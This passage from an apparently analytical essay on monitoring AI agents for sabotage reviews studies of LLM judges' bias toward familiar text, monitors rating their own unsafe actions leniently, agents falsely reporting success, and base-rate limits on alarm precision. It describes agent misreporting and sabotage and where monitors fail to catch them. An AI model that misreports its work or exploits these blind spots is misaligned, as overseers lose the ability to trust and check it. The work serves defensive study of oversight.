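With few cases, logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of the rare event. Suppose an operator ranks sessions by one measure of suspicion and looks for the point that best separates sabotage from honest work. With many honest sessions, the operator can estimate accurately how suspicious honest work can look. But the least suspicious of ten known cases of sabotage is probably more suspicious than the least suspicious case that could occur, so the operator sets the dividing point too high. This explanation,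 from King and Zeng, assumes that the known cases are a random sample. If they are only the cases that somebody noticed, the error will probably be larger.

For a simplified model, King and Zeng estimate the average error in the log-odds as

(π − 0.5) / [n × π × (1 − π)],

where n is the number of observations. With ten sabotaged sessions in 100,000, this is −0.05, which makes the odds of sabotage about 5% too low. When events are rare, the error is close to −1/(2k), where k is the number of real cases, so adding honest sessions hardly changes it.

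A 5% bias in the overall odds is minor and doesn't affect the ranking. Random error matters more. Even if the classifier only had to estimate the overall log-odds, ten cases would give a standard error of about 0.32, six times the bias. It must also estimate how much each feature of a transcript counts as evidence, and errors in those estimates change the ranking. If none of the ten known saboteurs skipped the check for duplicate records, the classifier can't learn from the labels that skipping it is suspicious.

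### Reweighting and logit adjustment

Developers often correct for imbalance by giving each rare example more weight in the training loss. In the pipeline, a weight of 9,999 on each of the ten sabotaged sessions would make their total weight equal to that of all the honest sessions. If a model is too simple to fit every example, this reweighting changes which mistakes it makes.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting some training examples more heavily than others largely disappears in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with relative class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The class weights made a clear difference early in training, but after many passes through the data the networks classified about the same share of test images as dogs, whatever the weights. On average, 82%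 of the differently weighted networks agreed on a given test image, compared with 78% of networks with the same class weights but different random starting points. The result was similar when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

This is probably because a large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade mistakes on one class against mistakes on the other. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* later gave a formal account of this. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large internal weights restored some of the class weights' influence, but how much depended on the strength of the penalty. They didn't test a ratio as extreme as 9,999:1.

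After training, logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from the classifier's score for that class (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020, *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*). This aims to minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class. Ordinary accuracy is a poor target here because a classifier that called every session honest would be right 99.99% of the time.

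With only two classes, this subtraction moves every session's log-odds by the same amount, just as King and Zeng's correction does. Recall at a given false-positive rate stays the same, so an operator who already chooses the threshold gains nothing. Menon and colleagues also build the adjustment into the training loss, so that the loss requires a rare class's score to exceed a common one's by a larger margin. In a neural network, this can change the solution and therefore the ranking of sessions, but it doesn't add any examples of sabotage.

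### Rare tasks and improbable answers

The best-known behavioural evidence for premise 2 is *Embers of Autoregression*. Its eleven tasks include the cipher test, in which GPT-4 did much worse when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues varied the probability by taking sentences from a news service, replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and, for the least probable set, shuffling the words. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of similar difficulty. The table gives some of GPT-4's other results, including a letter-counting result from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

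| Task | More common case | Accuracy | Less common case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | Probable sentence as the answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Counting letters | The answer is 30 | 97% | The answer is 29 | 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Usual rules | 42% | Rare variant of the rules | 23% |
| Encoding a cipher | Probable sentence as the input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

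GPT-4 is an old model, and in these tests it mostly answered without working through the problem first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

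The gap returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Accuracy on the cipher also still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer task. McCoy and colleagues suggest that overcoming the effect completely might require components that don't rely on probabilistic judgement, such as one that runs Python code.

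Newer models have made some of these tasks too easy to show an effect. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test on six models. Their combined accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning, and the two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. Reasoning can therefore remove nearly all the errors on a task of this kind, but the test didn't compare common answers with rare ones, so it can't show whether the models are still sensitive to probability.

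The o1 results suggest that sensitivity to probability appears mainly on tasks that are still difficult for a model. Judging whether an agent wrote a too-strict filter on purpose is probably difficult. It is also rare in the training text, whereas reviewing code for mistakes is common. If the pattern holds here, a prompted judge should be better at finding the faulty filter than at estimating how likely it is to be deliberate.

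## Whether language-model judges favour familiar text

A prompted judge gives a verdict on a transcript without reporting the probability it assigns to the text. Premise 3, that verdicts inherit the weakness of likelihood training, holds for such a judge only if its verdicts depend on that probability. Researchers have looked for this dependence mostly in judges that compare chatbots' written answers, and more recently in judges of agents' actions.

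### Low perplexity and high marks

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of whether language-model judges favour probable text in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score sentences that people had already scored. Some were English descriptions of database entries, and others were corrections of ungrammatical sentences. They subtracted the human score from the model's score for each sentence, then correlated the differences with the sentences' log-probabilities. The correlation would be zero if a model's errors were unrelated to probability. It was 0.38 on the descriptions and 0.43 on the corrections for GPT-3.5, and 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama. GPT-3.5's own probabilities were unavailable, so they used Llama's for both models. On the descriptions, GPT-3.5's correlation was higher for relevance (0.43)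 than for fluency (0.26), although fluency is the quality for which a probable sentence might deserve a higher score.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4's marks for news summaries. The summaries that GPT-4 gave 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, and those it gave 2 had an average of 8.2. The difference was in the same direction but much smaller when experts did the marking, with averages of 6.4 and 6.8.

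*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used perplexity to explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models and voted for the better one. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges.

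To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues computed the difference in the judge's perplexity between the two answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by that difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. They could do this for six of the eight judges, and five of the six clearly tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity. Four showed this tendency more strongly than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which they added later, also responded to perplexity more than people did.

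Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. Four of the six judges showed similar preferences in both groups when the difference in perplexity was the same. Since a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, the researchers concluded that judges favour their own answers because they favour familiar text, whoever wrote it.

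The biggest gap in this evidence is that GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, has no perplexity data, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to compute it. Individual cases suggest that something besides fluency was involved. When the prompt was to list "the blue items", GPT-4's answer began with a statement that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer, perhaps because it had been trained to state such limits. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because if people vote partly at random, a real link between perplexity and quality will look weaker in their votes than in the choices of a more consistent judge.

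### Quality, uncertainty and language

A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge's choices with the combined verdict of three other models, which they used as a measure of the answers' quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the three outside models chose them 54.5% of the time, so by this measure it did not favour its own answers. Other models, mainly small ones, still showed some bias. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters favoured its own answers by 41.7 percentage points more than the outside models did, and one with 14 billion by 2.1 points more. The combined verdict is an imperfect measure of quality, and matched human choices in 74 of 100 cases.

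Wording accounted for part of the remaining excess. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the excess for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

Judges may also seem to prefer their own answers because they don't know which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had answered wrongly or less well than a rival. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and checked whether the judge still chose the poor answer. On average, it did so nearly as often as it had chosen its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B favoured its own wrong answers 28.3% of the time, and other models' wrong answers slightly more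 often. However, on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

This result counts against the idea that judges recognise and reward their own answers. It counts less against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, that judges favour familiar text, because another model's wrong answer may be just as familiar to the judge as its own. The control doesn't distinguish a judge that guesses from one that favours fluent mistakes.

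Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices. A simple classifier could identify which model had made the choices half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing. Yet self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. If judges favoured anything they were likely to produce themselves, some preference should have appeared. The result fits a preference for familiar wording better, although picking story ingredients is very different from writing code.

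Perplexity does not fully explain how wording affects judges either. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Most judges leaned towards English when the question was in English, despite instructions to disregard language. Familiarity is an obvious explanation, since English dominates the training data of most models.

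To test whether judges favour familiar text, Zhou and colleagues tried to measure the perplexity of an answer's content without penalising phrasing the judge would not have used. They first collected the judge's own reply to each question. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the two candidate answers in the style of that reply, and calculated perplexity over only the words that carried the answer. The correlation between preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Adding language to a regression improved the predictions most for Yoruba, which has little text online, and much less for Chinese.

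Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexities are noisy. Noise weakens a correlation and can make some of perplexity's effect look like an effect of language, so perplexity may matter more than their results suggest. Even so, a judge can disfavour an unfamiliar kind of text for reasons that its perplexity doesn't capture, such as understanding the language poorly.

### When a model judges its own actions

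The studies above concern the quality of answers, but in *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as monitors of actions. These included repairs to real software, code with security holes, and emails that leaked confidential documents. They kept the action the same and changed its place in the conversation. In the baseline, the monitor read the action in a new conversation, as material from a user. In the second format, the action appeared as the monitor's own previous message, and a user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

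GPT-5's AUROC for telling its own working software repairs from failed ones was 0.99 when it rated them in a new conversation, 0.92 in the second format and 0.89 in the third. AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose more for failed repairs than for working ones. In one of the security tests, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Allowing more reasoning before the rating had no consistent effect.

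The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs, its AUROC was 0.99 in the second and third formats too. If the format had made the model more lenient in general, those ratings would also have risen, so Khullar and colleagues infer that a model recognises its own work in some way. They compare the effect to people's tendency to defend decisions they have already made, but leave the mechanism for later research. A developer who tests a monitor only on a fixed set of other models' actions could miss the problem.

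The monitor's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to the monitor, to another model or to nobody. Chae and colleagues describe labels as a clear source of bias because all ten of their judges gave higher marks to choices labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled as another model's. But the average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, so the two results are closer than that description suggests, and both shifts are small compared with a fall from 9 to 0.

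A preference for familiar wording cannot by itself explain why the same code gets a better rating in one place than in another. It might still contribute if a model recognises its own work by its low perplexity. That would fit the weak effect on other models' code, but it is a conjecture. A separate monitor that reads the transcript in a new conversation avoids most of the problem. In the pipeline example, the operator would face the problem if they asked the agent at the end of a session whether its filter had dropped any valid records.

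### Agents that wrongly report success

Giving the judge a new conversation does not help if the transcript itself is misleading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines false success, in which an agent reports finishing a task when it has not. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a program checks the final state of the database. Of 9,876 transcripts, 1,730 were failures. Based on the wording of the final message, 616 of these were false successes, 753 were honest failures, in which the agent admitted it could not finish, and the rest were unclear.

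Advani gave five judges a balanced sample and asked them whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones.

| Judge | Whole transcript | Closing message removed | Only requests and tool results | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
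| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

Prompts that gave the judge a checklist or told it to go through the transcript step by step did no better, and no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. All five judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may score higher.

Advani attributes the failure to confident language. For three of the judges, he compared transcripts that contained phrases of completion with those that contained admissions of failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average estimate that the task had failed was 0.27 to 0.36 lower for transcripts with phrases of completion. A confident ending is good evidence against an honest failure, but real and false successes both tend to end confidently, so the likelihood ratio of a confident ending between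 those two is close to 1.

From the table, this appears to be only part of the explanation. Removing the closing message raised the AUROC of four judges by at most 0.08. When everything the agent wrote was removed, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results, every judge scored 0.605 or below. These judges were evidently also poor at working out from the tool results whether the agent had done what the customer asked.

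When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A perfect judge would also get 0.5 on this comparison, because the judges had to say whether the task was complete, and it was incomplete in both groups. The low figures mean that an agent's claim of success made judges less likely to notice a failure than an admission did. This is a real weakness, but a less surprising one than doing worse than guessing at the assigned task.

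In AppWorld, a second benchmark, coding agents operate simulated personal apps, and the judges saw only the sequence of calls to those apps. The best AUROC was 0.537, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0.274 when its prompt stated that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change. Advani concludes that judges treated long, complex sequences as a sign of success. But the same objection applies here, because this test also compared false successes with honest failures. A perfect judge would score close to 0.537 on the question asked. A simple classifier reached 0.953, but it had been trained to separate these two groups.

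The comparison on tau2-bench is fairer, because both methods had to separate false successes from real ones. A classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. If an operator reviewed the 10% of transcripts that each method ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier but only 13% using the best judge, barely more than in a random 10%. The judge therefore missed evidence in the transcripts. Some of that evidence was specific to the setting, however, since classifiers trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70.

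This is the closest result described so far to the failure that the argument predicts, since the judges accepted sessions that looked like ordinary successful ones. But Advani measured phrases and sequences of calls, and did not test whether the judges' errors correlated with perplexity. False success also differs from subtle sabotage because it usually seems to be a mistake by the agent, and a database query is enough to reveal it.

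### How much would the bias matter to a monitor?

A judge's preference for fluent answers hides sabotage in particular only if sabotage is less surprising than honest work. Suppose the judge's suspicion score is the sum of two parts, one that reflects evidence of sabotage and one that rises with surprise. If sabotage and honest work are equally surprising on average, the second part only adds noise. It makes strange but honest repairs look more suspicious and ordinary loads look less suspicious, whether or not someone sabotaged them.

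The table shows the size of this effect if evidence scores for honest sessions follow a bell curve and sabotage shifts that curve up by two standard deviations. The weight on surprise is set so that the total score correlates at 0.35 with surprise among honest sessions, similar in strength to the correlation Zhou and colleagues found for preferences between answers.

| Judge | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
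|---|---|---|
| Ignores surprise | 0.92 | 37% |
| Leans on surprise, and sabotage is as surprising as honest work | 0.91 | 33% |
| Leans on surprise, and sabotage is one standard deviation less surprising | 0.86 | 21% |

A bias of this size would hurt the judge's performance only slightly in the second row but considerably in the third. The pipeline's too-strict filter is close to the second row because it barely changes a session's surprise score. In this example, the judge's main problem would be how little evidence the transcript contains. The table also assumes that the two parts add up. If a judge examined familiar code less carefully, it would also give the evidence less weight, and its performance could suffer more.

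A judge's bias toward familiar text may not come from next-token prediction. Fluent answers are often better and people prefer them, so a judge could learn to reward fluency during preference tuning. McCoy and colleagues' experiments in *Embers of Autoregression* do connect errors to next-token training, but mainly through the probability of the output, which for a judge is the verdict rather than the text being judged.

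Chen and colleagues found that, in one pairing, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 25.6 percentage points more often than the outside verdict justified, compared with 0.2 points for the version with further training. This suggests that the bias starts in pretraining and that later training can remove most of it. However, each version judged its own answers, so the two judges read different texts. The base version was also not trained to follow instructions and needed two worked examples in the prompt to judge at all.

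### An experiment that would test the cause

The closest existing experiment concerns retrievers, models that rank documents by their relevance to a search query. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite documents at several randomness settings, which changed their perplexity but kept their meaning nearly the same. Less random versions had lower perplexity, and the retrievers gave them higher relevance scores. To estimate the effect of perplexity, the researchers first predicted each document's perplexity only from whether a person or a model had written it, then used the predicted perplexity to explain the relevance score. Higher perplexity lowered the score in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and the effect was statistically significant in 10 of them.

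The two-step method works only if a model's rewriting affects relevance scores solely through perplexity. That is doubtful, because rewriting can also make a text clearer or better organised. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that, in a simplified retriever, the adjustments that improve retrieval partly coincide with those that improve word prediction. No such argument covers a prompted judge, which produces a verdict in words.

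A test for monitors could begin with several versions of the same harmful action. For the pipeline, researchers could write filters that all drop the same valid records from a test table, and run them to check. Some versions would be in common coding styles and others in rare ones, with similar length and readability. Each would have an honest counterpart in the same style that drops nothing it should keep. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a suitable definition of bias. If T is a change that preserves the content and logic of an answer x, and s is the judge's score, an unbiased judge satisfies

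average of s(T(x)) = average of s(x).

The honest counterparts are necessary because a judge might give lower suspicion scores to any filter written in a common style. If scores fell equally for harmful and honest filters, the judge would still separate them equally well within each style, and an operator could correct the bias by setting a different threshold for each style. If scores fell more for the harmful filters, the familiar style would be making the judge worse at distinguishing sabotage from honest work.

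Even this would leave a doubt, because common and rare styles differ in more than perplexity. A stronger design would change the judge instead of the code. Researchers could continue next-token training on two copies of one model, giving each copy harmless code in a different style, with no reviews or verdicts in the training text. Both copies would then judge the same harmful and honest filters in both styles. If each copy became worse at detecting sabotage in the style it had trained on, the extra likelihood training would be the cause, since nothing else differed between the copies.

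The same experiment could start from the base model and from versions of it after instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. If the effect were strong in the base model but absent after the later stages, that would mean likelihood training creates the weakness but ordinary further training removes it. An effect that persisted through every stage would be the best evidence yet for premise 3.

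Judges from different developers could be added, with every judge scoring every filter. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a similar design, treating a judge's model family as a factor in a fully crossed experiment. Each judge's scores could then be compared with its own perplexities and with the other judges' perplexities. Mixing different models would cancel some of the bias if each judge was lenient only towards code that it found familiar itself, but would help much less if all the judges were lenient towards the same code.

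## Why most alarms are false when sabotage is rare

An operator who acts on a monitor's verdicts needs to know what fraction of its alarms are real. If sabotage is rare enough, most alarms will be false, even from a monitor that is very good at telling sabotage from honest work.

Let π be the base rate of sabotage, R the monitor's recall and F its false-positive rate. Among N sessions, the monitor raises N × π × R true alarms and N × (1 − π) × F false ones, so

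precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a form of Bayes' rule that is easier to use:

odds that an alarm is real = [π/(1 − π)] × (R/F).

R/F is the likelihood ratio of an alarm. If one session in 10,000 is sabotage, R/F must be about 10,000 before an alarm is as likely to be real as false.

### A judge with 95% recall

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon monitors notice that a coding agent has gone "rogue", for example by sending secrets to an outside server, mining cryptocurrency or installing a back door. Language models wrote the sessions, following 127 patterns of misconduct drawn from real incidents and security databases. The best monitor was GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to judge each step before the agent carried it out. It flagged 95.4% of 108 rogue sessions and 5.6% of 108 clean sessions on the same tasks, so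 its R/F is about 17.

Half of those 216 sessions are rogue. In the benchmark's larger test set, 8.1% are rogue, and Felicia and colleagues calculate a precision of about 60% at that base rate. The table extends their calculation to rarer sabotage.

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 sessions | False alarms per 100,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,700 | 2,800 | 94% |
| 8.1% | 7,727 | 5,146 | 60% |
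| 1% | 954 | 5,544 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5,594 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5,599 | 0.17% |

The last row covers the data pipeline, where ten in 100,000 sessions are sabotaged. The judge would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 5,600 false alarms, so an operator would read nearly 590 flagged transcripts for each real case. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.170% to 0.178%. For half of the flagged transcripts to be real cases, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, nearly 600 times lower than the measured rate.

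When sabotage is this rare, a judge that misses more of it can be the better choice if it also raises fewer false alarms. Felicia and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Its precision in the pipeline would be about 1%, nearly six times GPT-4.1-mini's.

These projections rest on very few false alarms. The 5.6% rate comes from six false alarms in 108 clean sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.6% to 11.6%. A judge that raised no false alarms in 108 clean sessions could still have a true rate of up to 2.7%. A developer would need about 30,000 clean sessions with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.01%.

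Longer sessions could raise the false-alarm rate. StepShield's sessions average 12.7 steps, and one flagged step is enough to flag the session. If false flags occur independently across steps, a rate of 5.6% per session is about 0.45% per step, and a 200-step session would have a 60% chance of a false alarm. The recall figure is also slightly inflated, because 7% of the judge's detections came before the agent had done anything wrong.

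### How mild an 8% base rate is

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests a harder task at almost the same base rate, 8%. The monitor sees only the early steps of a plan, each of them defensible, and has to predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act, such as rigging admissions to a doctoral programme. The benchmark reports each model's precision at the 8% base rate, and the odds formula converts it to the precision at the pipeline's base rate.

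| Monitor | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | unknown |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 27% | 89% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 32% | 45% | 0.09% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14% | 35% | 0.06% |

*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and at least 70% of its alarms are real. No model met both conditions overall, although GPT-5.4 did on the plans that were set in academia.

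GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, but the benchmark has at most about 1,000 ethical plans, so the model's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, only about 2% of its alarms in the pipeline would be correct. The benchmark is too small to show whether GPT-5.4 would be an excellent monitor in the pipeline or whether nearly all its alarms would be false.

The 8% comes from the share of requests to chatbots that are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. Felicia and colleagues defend their 8.1% as conservative because failure rates on other benchmarks are 24% or more, but failure rates on benchmarks built to provoke failures are little evidence of how often models fail in ordinary work. Both figures are about 800 times the pipeline's base rate, which is itself invented, and nobody knows the real rate.

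### AUROC leaves out the base rate

AUROC does not depend on how rare sabotage is, because it always compares one sabotaged session with one honest one. AUROC also weights every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% equally, but an operator can use only the lowest rates when sabotage is rare.

Two monitors with the same AUROC of 0.75 can differ widely in precision. The first ranks half of all sabotaged sessions above every honest session and scatters the other half at random among the honest ones, so an operator can catch half the sabotage with no false alarms. The second places every sabotaged session in the top half of the honest scores, with all positions in that half equally likely. No threshold gives the second monitor an R/F above 2, so its precision in the pipeline never exceeds 0.02%.

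A high AUROC does not remove the problem. The earlier bell-curve monitor, with a shift of three standard deviations, had an AUROC of 0.98. For half of its alarms in the pipeline to be real, the operator would have to raise the threshold until recall fell to about 10%. The monitor would then catch one of the ten sabotaged sessions and raise one false alarm.

### What intrusion detection learned

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. If a detector flags all of these records and 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags only 70% of the intrusion records, 58% of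 its alarms are still real. But if it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it misses no intrusion records.

Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions. When he compared published tests with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, including all the anomaly detectors based on statistics of normal behaviour. Some others came close, including the best detector of known attack patterns, but he doubted that the results would carry over to real networks. He also stressed that nobody had shown the requirement to be impossible to meet.

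In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection based on machine learning was rarely used in practice to detect network intrusions, despite being common in research. One reason was the harm that errors do. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but every false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, good data for training and testing are scarce, and an analyst alerted to something unusual still has to work out what it means and what to do about it. They also argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to known examples than at finding things unlike anything seen before.

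Most of these reasons apply to surprise scores on agent transcripts. The harmless log entries that ruined CAPTAIN's results on one of the ATLAS attacks illustrate the problem of variety. A prompted judge at least partly avoids one of these problems because its output can identify the suspicious step and explain why it was flagged. This makes each alarm quicker to check, but not more likely to be real.

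### People who review mostly false alarms

If checking one transcript takes ten minutes, reviewing the judge's alarms in the pipeline would take about 935 hours per 100,000 sessions, nearly all of it spent on honest ones. Reviewers may also become less accurate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but based on research on power stations and other industrial plants, he expected most operators to stop trusting a system long before half its alarms were false.

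Psychologists have studied a related effect in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-ray images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

The effect has replicated, but its cause is less clear. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had twenty people look for tools among other objects and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer.

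| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people often saw the rare target but had already answered "no" out of habit. If so, reviewers who can go back to a transcript should be much less affected by rarity. But the study had only ten people in each group, too few to rule out a smaller effect, and the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% when people could correct their answers.

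Radiologists take far longer over each picture, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study that found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy. A later study in a working clinic did find an effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers. According to the news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. This study is probably the best guide to transcript review, since the readers were experts doing their real job at their own pace.

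*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, and the rarest items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. Still, real cases would make up 0.17% of the alarms in the judge's queue, so they would be about as rare as these items.

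People do not always miss more targets when targets are rare. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 80% or 20% of displays. Those who were told after each answer whether it was right missed more targets when targets were rare. Those who got no feedback did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback and still found many misses, perhaps because their targets were ten times rarer. Reviewers of transcripts seldom learn whether they were right, so it is hard to predict whether they would miss more sabotage or raise more false alarms.

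If reviewers missed 30% of the real cases in their queue, the combined recall of the judge and reviewers would fall from 95% to 67%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped, and they also increased false alarms. An operator could do something similar by regularly giving reviewers a batch of transcripts with many known cases of sabotage.

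### Every detector has this problem

Rare sabotage lowers the precision of any monitor that raises false alarms, whether or not it was trained on likelihood. Precision depends only on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate, so the same formula applies to a language model, a list of rules or a detector of hijacked agents. In StepShield, the monitor with the worst false-alarm problem was a list of 847 text patterns, which flagged 86% of rogue sessions and 78% of clean ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, its precision was 8.9%, hardly better than picking sessions at random.

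The benchmark *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives a similar comparison for tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. It assumes that about 2% of references are false. At that base rate, the best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of about 16%. A program that only looks up each publication's identifier in a registry had a low false-positive rate of 4.3%, but it caught so few invented references that its precision would be about 9%.

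Likelihood training would be at fault only if it gave monitors a lower R/F than other methods do on the same sessions. In StepShield, the likelihood-trained judge had the higher ratio, about 17 compared with 1.1 for the patterns. But most of StepShield's rogue acts are much less subtle than a too-strict filter, so the judge might not have the same advantage in the pipeline.

### Spending a limited review budget

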